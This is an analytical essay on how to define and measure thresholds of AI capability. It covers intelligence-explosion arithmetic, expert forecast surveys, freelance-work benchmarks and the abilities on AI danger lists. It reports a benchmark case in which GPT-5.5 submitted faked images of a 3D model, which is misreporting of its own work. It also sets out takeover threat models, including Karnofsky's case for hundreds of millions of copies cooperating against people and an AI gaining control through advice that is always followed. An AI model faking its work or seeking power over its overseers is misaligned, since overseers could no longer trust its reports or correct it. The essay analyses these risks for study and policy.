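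Thorstad's main objection, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper, is that hardware improved at roughly this speed but intelligence did not. Over the last fifty years, better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. Exponential growth in computing power then produces only linear growth in the rating.

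This is a good objection to Bostrom's figure, since a computer that is twice as fast is not obviously twice as intelligent. But it is unclear what "diminishing" means without a unit of intelligence. On the chess rating scale, every 200 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about three, ignoring draws. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds. An explosion depends instead on how much faster a better system gets research done.

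Critics of Thorstad reply that research can speed up even as it becomes harder, as long as the researchers improve quickly enough. Suppose AI systems do all the research, they work twice as fast each time their ability doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. How long later doublings take then depends on how much more work each one requires than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
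|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough. In the top row, every improvement is harder to find than the last, yet in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into 48 months. In the bottom row, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

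Thorstad does not claim certainty. Diminishing returns are one of five reasons he gives for doubting an explosion, and he asks those who predict one to show that growth would outpace them. This is fair, because nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between growth and diminishing returns, and they warn that the difference between the rates is hard to measure at the start and may change later. They also expect frictions to slow any real system well before it reaches infinity. For instance, progress that would otherwise take weeks might take years if it required new chip factories. Some of Thorstad's critics accept this but reply that it would hardly make the problem less urgent.

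On this account, the causal threshold depends on how fast research gets harder and how much of it AI does, not on a level of intelligence. The second factor could produce something like a sharp threshold, because most of the acceleration comes when the last human steps disappear. If AI does half of the steps in research instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, research becomes at most twice as fast. At 90 percent the limit is ten times, and at 99 percent it is a hundred. However, waiting for an experiment to finish is also a step, and a more intelligent system can't always remove it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers disagree about the risks, the timing and whether repeated self-improvement is possible.

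### The case against a single moment

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be already superhuman at many tasks. If they are right, machines will not overtake people at everything at once. The researchers think a series of transformative changes across many areas of science and technology may be a more accurate picture than one large step.

Some of these changes might not require any new ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running an AI task falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An ability that only a few companies can afford now would become available to almost anyone, which could change the world a great deal without any system crossing a threshold of intelligence.

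OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. This was partly why it initially withheld GPT-2, a model that is very weak by current standards. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one of many systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. This affects its approach to safety, because if progress is continuous, a company can release each system, see what goes wrong and use the lessons on the next, rather than only practise for a single moment.

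That second approach works only if the next system is similar enough to the last one for the lessons to apply. Continuous progress does not guarantee this, because it can still be very fast. A company whose AI goes steadily from doing 10 percent of its research to 90 percent within a year has little time to learn from each system before the next one arrives.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", denied in 2025 that AGI is a milestone. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable success and which mattered as soon as it existed. A company's announcement of AGI would give others much less to act on, because people could dispute it and businesses would take years or decades to reorganise their work around the system.

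This argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, since a hospital can't replace its procedures within a week of a better model coming out. It is less persuasive about AI research, because the company that builds a model can use it in its own laboratory the same day. If there is a causal threshold in AI research, it could be crossed before hospitals change their procedures.

### From infrahuman to optimal

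A scale from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, uses several thresholds instead of one and applies them to one domain at a time. It compares a system with the people who build or operate it.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | It can do nothing that its operators can't | Chess programs against a master, 1966 |
| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but sometimes surprising | Chess programs, 1986 |
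| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess, 1991 |
| High-human | It matches exceptional people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess programs, 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs, around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It is far above people, often in ways they don't understand | Go programs, beginning in 2017 |
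| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Draughts programs, 2007 |

Even in chess, which is a single task with a clear winner, programs took about 40 years to get from the bottom of this scale to superhuman and roughly ten more to become efficient. The order of the levels is not fixed. A noughts-and-crosses program is optimal but not superhuman, because people can also play perfectly. A system can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient, if it usually shocks the experts but occasionally makes a mistake they can spot.

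The levels are useful because they justify different conclusions. If a system is par-human, people can no longer count on beating it in a contest. If it is superhuman, they should expect it to do some things they had thought impossible. If it is efficient, it will not miss any opportunity that a person can see.

Suppose an engineer finds a way round the lock that stops an AI from changing its own permissions, but leaves it there because the AI will probably never notice. The engineer could be right if the AI is merely smarter than the engineer, since a stronger player can overlook a move that a weaker one sees, but not if the AI is efficient relative to humans at computer security. Similarly, someone might predict that a trading program will follow one strategy when another looks clearly more profitable. If the program is trying to maximise its earnings and is efficient at trading, either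 the prediction is wrong or the other strategy is not as good as it looks. Neither conclusion would follow if the AI were only smarter than humans, even by a large margin.

Efficiency doesn't show what a system is trying to do, so both examples must assume that separately. Efficiency is also hard to establish. OpenAI Five, for example, can't have been efficient at Dota 2, because ordinary players soon found reliable ways to beat it. The "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence requires much the same thing as efficiency, but across all work instead of in one domain. This is even harder to confirm, because one useful piece of human advice on any task would show that a system doesn't meet the definition.

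### How the wording of a question moves the date

If experts shared a clear idea of when machines surpass people, small changes to a question should not change their answers much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about that point in two ways. One group gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

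An occupation is made up of tasks, or is one large task, so a machine that is better at every task should be better at every occupation too. Yet the researchers' combined forecasts put the milestone for occupations many decades after the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues found this gap in all three rounds of the survey. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50 percent chance.

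| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, so respondents had just been thinking about particular jobs. They may also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or ignored the instruction about adoption. This is only a guess, but the mention of surgeons probably matters, because it is easier to believe that a machine can do "every task" before trying to imagine it performing surgery.

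The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. For machines that are better at every task, the first group's answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The answers about an intelligence explosion were also hard to reconcile. The median researcher gave the argument for one about an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance after 30 years. These results suggest that many researchers have no particular threshold in mind, though they don't show that there isn't one.

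The forecasts are also old. In 2023 the researchers thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within about three years AI had produced the Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues list, and one of the prize problems concerns those equations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress, though their forecasts were better than those of superforecasters and the public.

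Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gives 2047 as the survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, a position they could share without agreeing on a date.

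In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23 percent. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, which is quite different. If every member were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all be certain that most of the panel would not. The institute has since corrected the wording.

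### Milestones that a company would notice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones. Two of them depend on a choice an AI company might make.

| Milestone | Test | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028, in one forecaster's April estimate |
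| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, as of November |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, as of November |

The first two tests avoid much of the trouble with lists and aggregation rules. Nobody has to decide how much debugging should count compared with choosing a good experiment, because a company forced to choose between its people and its AI would weigh those skills itself, with its own money at stake. But real companies can keep both, so observers must guess which they would prefer. An AI could also pass the test while people were still useful. If AI researchers alone do better than human researchers alone, but the two together do better still, the AI is a Superhuman AI Researcher without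 being efficient in Arbital's sense.

Superhuman AI Researcher is the closest of the three to the causal threshold in Good's argument, since it concerns only AI research, the work through which AI might improve itself. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is much closer to a definition of superintelligence, though it doesn't require AI to outperform experts by a large margin.

Even the narrowest milestone is difficult to tie to an existing scale. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they previously used METR's time horizons to predict Automated Coder, but concluded that it was unclear how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and they extrapolate how often that gain doubles.

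The November forecasts come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The largest single piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Their new estimates for Superhuman AI Researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

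The evidence behind the change is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their dates have moved both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the group had put superintelligence at 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. That last change came from new evidence about the same milestone, unlike the gap between tasks and occupations.

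Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow down before they reach Superhuman AI Researcher, rather than wait until AI surpasses experts at everything. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend), and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

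## Which capabilities drive risk, and how a checklist can miss them

A company that waited until AI surpassed people in every field, not just AI research, would be relying on a list of human abilities to warn it of danger. Such a list can miss real dangers and can also raise false alarms.

Doing at least as well as the chosen humans on every item in a checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be seriously dangerous. A system could fail most of the items and still be excellent at the few that matter for doing harm. One that passes every item could still be harmless if it has no harmful goal and nobody dangerous can get hold of it.

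Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. This section is about risks of that kind, although the evidence so far comes from much smaller harms.

### The abilities on the danger lists

Sotala starts from a gap in the common argument that an AI could become superintelligent and then take over the world. Superintelligence matters here only because the argument assumes that a superintelligence would have the abilities needed for a takeover. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, and people watching for superintelligence might overlook it because it was stupid in other respects. It could fail nearly every item on a checklist of human abilities, whereas the machine that could conquer the earth but can't cook fails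 only one.

He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, adding that others no doubt exist. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that such capabilities could emerge at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

Bostrom had drawn up a longer list in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 5*, summarises it as six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money.

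*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) sets a more flexible condition. A system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples overlap a good deal with Bostrom's.

| Ability | Bostrom, 2014 | Sotala, 2018 | Carlsmith, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
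| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Science and technology | Yes | Biological warfare only | Yes |
| Strategy | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Making money | Yes | Not listed | Partly, as business strategy |
| Improving AI | Yes | Not listed | Partly, as research |

Manipulation and hacking appear in all three columns, but neither has its own domain in the AGI score, although hearing does. A system that could neither see nor hear would lose 20 of the score's 100 points, but it could be just as good at finding flaws in software, because software is text. Burnell and colleagues come closer to covering manipulation, because they include persuasion and deception in social cognition.

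The three standards also differ greatly. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is harder than beating the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard. Carlsmith asks only for superiority to the best humans, and acknowledges that this will include some systems that might not be much of a threat, even in large numbers.

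Sotala doesn't set a fixed level of ability at which an AI poses a major risk, because that level depends on the world's defences. The better the world can protect itself against biological warfare, for example, the better an AI would have to be at it to pose a major risk. In some cases human ability is already enough, since whoever is in charge of a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being unusually clever.

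Carlsmith's two further conditions concern how a system works rather than how well it scores. The first, agentic planning, means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The second, strategic awareness, means that this model represents reasonably well what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use the answer in its plans.

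The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense, because it isn't using the plan to achieve anything.

These conditions fit Carlsmith's subject, AI that seeks power for itself. They are not strictly necessary for danger in general, because a system with no plans of its own could still help a person who has harmful plans and supplies the strategic awareness. Carlsmith would probably not object, since he writes that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

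### Human level as a stand-in for danger

Even as a rough guide to danger, human level becomes less accurate as AI improves. It was a sensible shortcut for decades, because a system far below human level at most things was probably far from dangerous too.

Suppose AI reaches human level at five abilities in 2025, 2026, 2027, 2030 and 2034, and that some serious harm requires only the first three. The harm becomes possible in 2027, but the list isn't complete until 2034. In 2000, someone who used the 2034 date to estimate when the harm would become possible would have expected to wait 34 years instead of 27, about a quarter too long. In 2026, the same person would expect to wait eight years when only one was left. The error is seven years in both cases, but by 2026 it makes up most of the expected wait.

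People also tend to assume that a machine needs the same abilities they use to get a result. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents and won by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players had a blind spot that much weaker players learned to exploit. Before such programs existed, an expert might well have listed the missing skill as a requirement for top-level Go. Similarly, an AI that is bad at choosing research projects might make up for it by trying a thousand of them.

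The Go example is also mildly reassuring, because people can sometimes defeat a much stronger system by finding a gap in its abilities. In Go, they could play as many practice games as they liked while looking for one.

Reaching human level can also be a false alarm. A system exactly like a human researcher would speed up research only as much as one more researcher would. If a system speeds up research a great deal, it must differ from a person in some way, such as being cheaper to employ or easier to duplicate.

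Victoria Krakovna argues in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* that the word "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness and human emotions, which an AI wouldn't need in order to be dangerous. The word also makes it easy to dismiss each new achievement as not showing "true intelligence", even though the risk depends on what a system can do. And people associate intelligence more with mathematical skill than with political skill, although political skill is closer to the manipulation and deception that might let a system overpower humans.

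Krakovna suggests replacing "superintelligence" with "superhuman capabilities". This is good advice for a conversation about risk, but anyone who follows it still has to specify which capabilities to watch.

### Famous theorems and freelance work

In autumn 2026 AI settled several famous mathematical problems. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, it produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October, OpenAI's with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them computer-checkable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*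 (2026), the two models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

Yet Claude Fable 5.2 fails at most of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real commissions. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 Upwork freelancers, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site, and bought samples of their past work. Each sample contained the brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished product. The researchers added some projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240 projects, including video games, product designs, buildings and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken more than 100 hours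 or cost more than $10,000.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators don't use a detailed marking scheme, because Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet every criterion in one and still look unprofessional. Even so, the evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues published only ten of the projects, to keep the rest out of training data.

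The reference group here is one professional per project. A second professional would presumably also fall short of the first on some projects, so human level on this test is probably somewhat below 100 percent.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, about twice the rate of the next model. The comparison was not quite even, because Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the others up to $50. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it can solve nearly all the problems in a set of extremely difficult mathematics but complete only about a fifth of these freelance jobs.

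Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that in the next round, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Those six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

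Part of the explanation is that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts, but it can't check a logo that way. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI, the AI evaluators put GPT-5.5's automation rate at nearly three times the true figure. To judge a project fairly, an evaluator has to open the files in professional software and look at them as a client would. The models were also bad at this when they did the projects themselves.

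Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though he finds these gaps harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

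Someone who used the Remote Labor Index as a checklist would have concluded in November that AI was less than halfway to human level. Meanwhile, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI had found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give an ordinary user more control than they should have. In this case the AI also drafted the repairs, but finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. It also doesn't require skill in architecture or animation, which the index tests.

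Mazeika and colleagues wanted self-contained tasks for the index, so they left out projects that require dealing with other people. They also left out programming that is hard to judge on a web page. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark about automating jobs, but they exclude most tasks that would test persuasion or hacking, which the index was never meant to measure. We could therefore learn little from a high or low score about these two abilities, which appear on all three danger lists.

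The gap between mathematics and freelance work may not last. The automation rate for freelance work rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in just over a year and could approach human level soon. The gap may then look like a delay of a year or two, but even a short delay would matter if the harm came before AI reached human level at freelance work.

### What no human can do

Lists of human abilities also omit things that no human can do. Genewein and colleagues describe six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computing power increases. The last column of the table gives the closest AGI score domain for each advantage.

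| Advantage | What it allows | Closest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Faster internal processing | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Speed |
| Larger memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Working memory, general knowledge |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps even while running | None |
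| Perfect copying | Duplicating a system with everything it has learned, pausing it, or restoring a backup | None |
| Sharing experience | Passing on what one copy learns to many others | None |

The AGI score stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so even the domains that correspond to an advantage can't measure how large that advantage is.

Copying an AI and sharing what each copy learns matter most for risk. A hospital that wants another surgeon as good as its best one has to find or train that person, which takes years. A company that wants another copy of its best AI needs only a computer to run it on. If one copy learns something useful, the company can give the same training to all the others. Genewein and colleagues caution that records of someone else's experience are not always enough for learning tasks that involve making decisions, so sharing has limits.

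Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of machines. Brains might be more energy-efficient in principle. The researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and communicate so little information, and that a machine without this bottleneck might never need to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

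These lists also omit falling cost. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. As a system's price falls, far more people can afford to use it, even though its capability profile stays the same.

Holden Karnofsky combines copying and cost in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. His argument rests on the fact that training a model takes much more computation than running it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at human speed. Then the computing power used for training is enough to run one copy for

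10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years. It is also enough to run 300 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky used estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and also arrived at several hundred million copies. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy more computers and run more copies. Each would have only human abilities, so the whole population would count as "human level" on a checklist.

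The number depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If a system has to reason at length to reach human level, and this takes a hundred times as much computation, only three million copies could run instead of 300 million. That is still a very large organization, but far fewer than a tenth of the world's workers.

One objection is that people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects that such a large population would probably find a way to protect itself. A second objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can dominate. He replies that a balance of power is little help if the AIs cooperate against people. That reply depends on an assumption he states at the start, that all these systems for some reason want to overthrow humanity. His argument is therefore about whether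 they could succeed, and he leaves the question of whether they would try for later essays.

### Why passing the list is not enough

A well-educated adult does fairly well on most of these lists, but very few well-educated adults endanger the world. A single slow, expensive machine with the same abilities, running in a locked laboratory, would be similarly unlikely to do so. How dangerous it became would depend on its goals and the world around it, which a capability profile doesn't cover.

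AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* splits the usual argument for extinction risk into separate steps, which makes the role of goals explicit. The last step says that if most superhuman AI systems that pursue goals have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. Someone who thinks companies will manage to give AI good goals could accept that step and expect superhuman AI within a few years, but still not expect a disaster.

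Carlsmith explains why an AI's goals matter so much by comparing AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it doesn't respond to the people cleaning it up. An AI that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it. He argues that an AI that doesn't seek power could still do a lot of harm, but people could much more easily notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

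A test of ability may not reveal what a system tends to do with that ability. In one Remote Labor Index project that 新智元 describes, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. GPT-5.5 failed the project, but the automation rate doesn't distinguish faked work from an honest failure.

Risk also depends on who has access to a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available to organizations that apply for it and do beneficial work in those fields. Anthropic offers the model in two forms because it considers the same abilities acceptable for some users and too risky for others. A profile of the underlying model's abilities can't show the difference between Fable and Mythos.

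In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop, a news site. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

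Those open models were not the most capable ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model in October about level on cybersecurity with the top closed models of six or seven months earlier, so the best models had had similar abilities since spring. Attacks rose once such abilities were cheap and widely available, although other changes over the summer, such as better automated tools, may have contributed.

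Cost alone can have this effect. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $100. A budget of $10,000 pays for 100 attempts and yields 0.1 successes on average. If the cost falls to $5, the same budget pays for 2,000 attempts and the average rises to two. If defenders then fix enough weaknesses that only one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, the average returns to 0.1. The harm rises twentyfold and falls again with no change in the attacker's skill or the AI's ability.

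These attacks did far less harm than Sotala's ten million deaths, and the same reasoning may not apply to harms on that scale. An attack that depends on a rare ability doesn't become possible just because common abilities become easier to obtain. But the attacks do show that AI can cause harm without being able to do anything new.

Defenders can also respond in ways that have nothing to do with AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets and make people trade in person, on paper, than let this happen. This is probably right if one trader is visibly winning everything, though people might take some time to agree that this was happening.

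How people use a system can matter more than how tightly they confine it. Sotala imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice. The advice has always been right, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it, and the AI is in control without escaping. The same AI would be less dangerous in a company that regularly overruled it, even if this made the company less profitable. Sotala also points out that people might release an AI deliberately, for instance because their competitors have released theirs.

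*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligent computer might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse.

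Davis's objection works well against inferring great power from a high general score. It is weaker against the danger lists, because Bostrom, Sotala and Carlsmith chose their items for the power they might bring. Some doubt remains, though, about how that power grows with ability. A system ten times as good as the best human at finding flaws in software might find nearly all of them, but one ten times as good at persuasion might persuade only slightly more people, because many would refuse to listen to it.

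### What a general measure can still do

General measures are still useful, because Krakovna expects the dangerous abilities to develop together, since all of them probably increase as companies build larger models. In the discussion below her essay, a commenter worried that talking about separate capabilities would prompt people to ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. Krakovna agreed that this was a possible drawback, but replied that such an ability can arise unintentionally as a side effect of making a language model useful and good at modelling the world. Another commenter preferred phrases like "cognitive ability" because they suggest why these abilities go together, while "capability" could also refer to the strength of a robot's arm.

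Leading models tend to be good at several things at once. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 170 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering. If the points are comparable, the difference is about what the best models gain in five months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Astra's mathematics score would have predicted its software score quite well, but would have been a much worse guide to its 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The correlation is therefore more useful for predicting one benchmark score from another than for predicting performance on jobs. Nobody knows whether benchmark scores would predict skill at persuasion or strategy well, as with software engineering, or poorly, as with the Remote Labor Index.

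A general system might also acquire abilities it lacks. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI with strong AI research skills and poor social skills, which could use its research skills to develop its social skills. A low score on one item is therefore less reassuring, particularly if the system is good at improving AI. But acquiring an ability would take time and computing power, and the people running the system might notice.

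The best argument for a general measure is that a list of known dangers is also incomplete. Sotala expects some combinations of abilities that nobody has thought of yet could be as dangerous as superintelligence. If a company tests for five dangerous abilities and finds all five unchanged, it has learned nothing about a sixth. But if a general index rises by 15 points between two models while the five test results barely change, something else has improved a great deal, and the company has a reason to find out what before releasing the new model. The index can't identify what improved, and most of the time the improvement will be harmless, such as better mathematics.

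A general index does not help detect a small model trained for one dangerous purpose, because most of the model's scores could stay low. A test for that particular ability would detect the model, but only if someone had thought to write the test.

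## Thresholds in company policies, contracts and laws

A contract or law has to specify in advance who does the measuring, which result triggers action and what must happen then, whereas a company tracking an index can decide what a rise means after seeing it. Drafters have tried three kinds of threshold: comparisons between AI and people in general, particular dangerous abilities, and indirect measures such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

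| Design | Who measures | What triggers action | How it can miss a danger | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General comparison with humans | Often nobody in particular | A verdict that AI surpasses people | A jagged system does harm before it qualifies | A broadly able system is harmless |
| Specific capabilities | Mostly the developer | A test result, or a failure to rule the ability out | The danger isn't on the list, or the test doesn't bring it out | The test is easier than the real crime |
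| Stand-ins | The developer, from its own records | A number of operations or dollars | A small or efficient developer stays below the number | A large model turns out to be weak |

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

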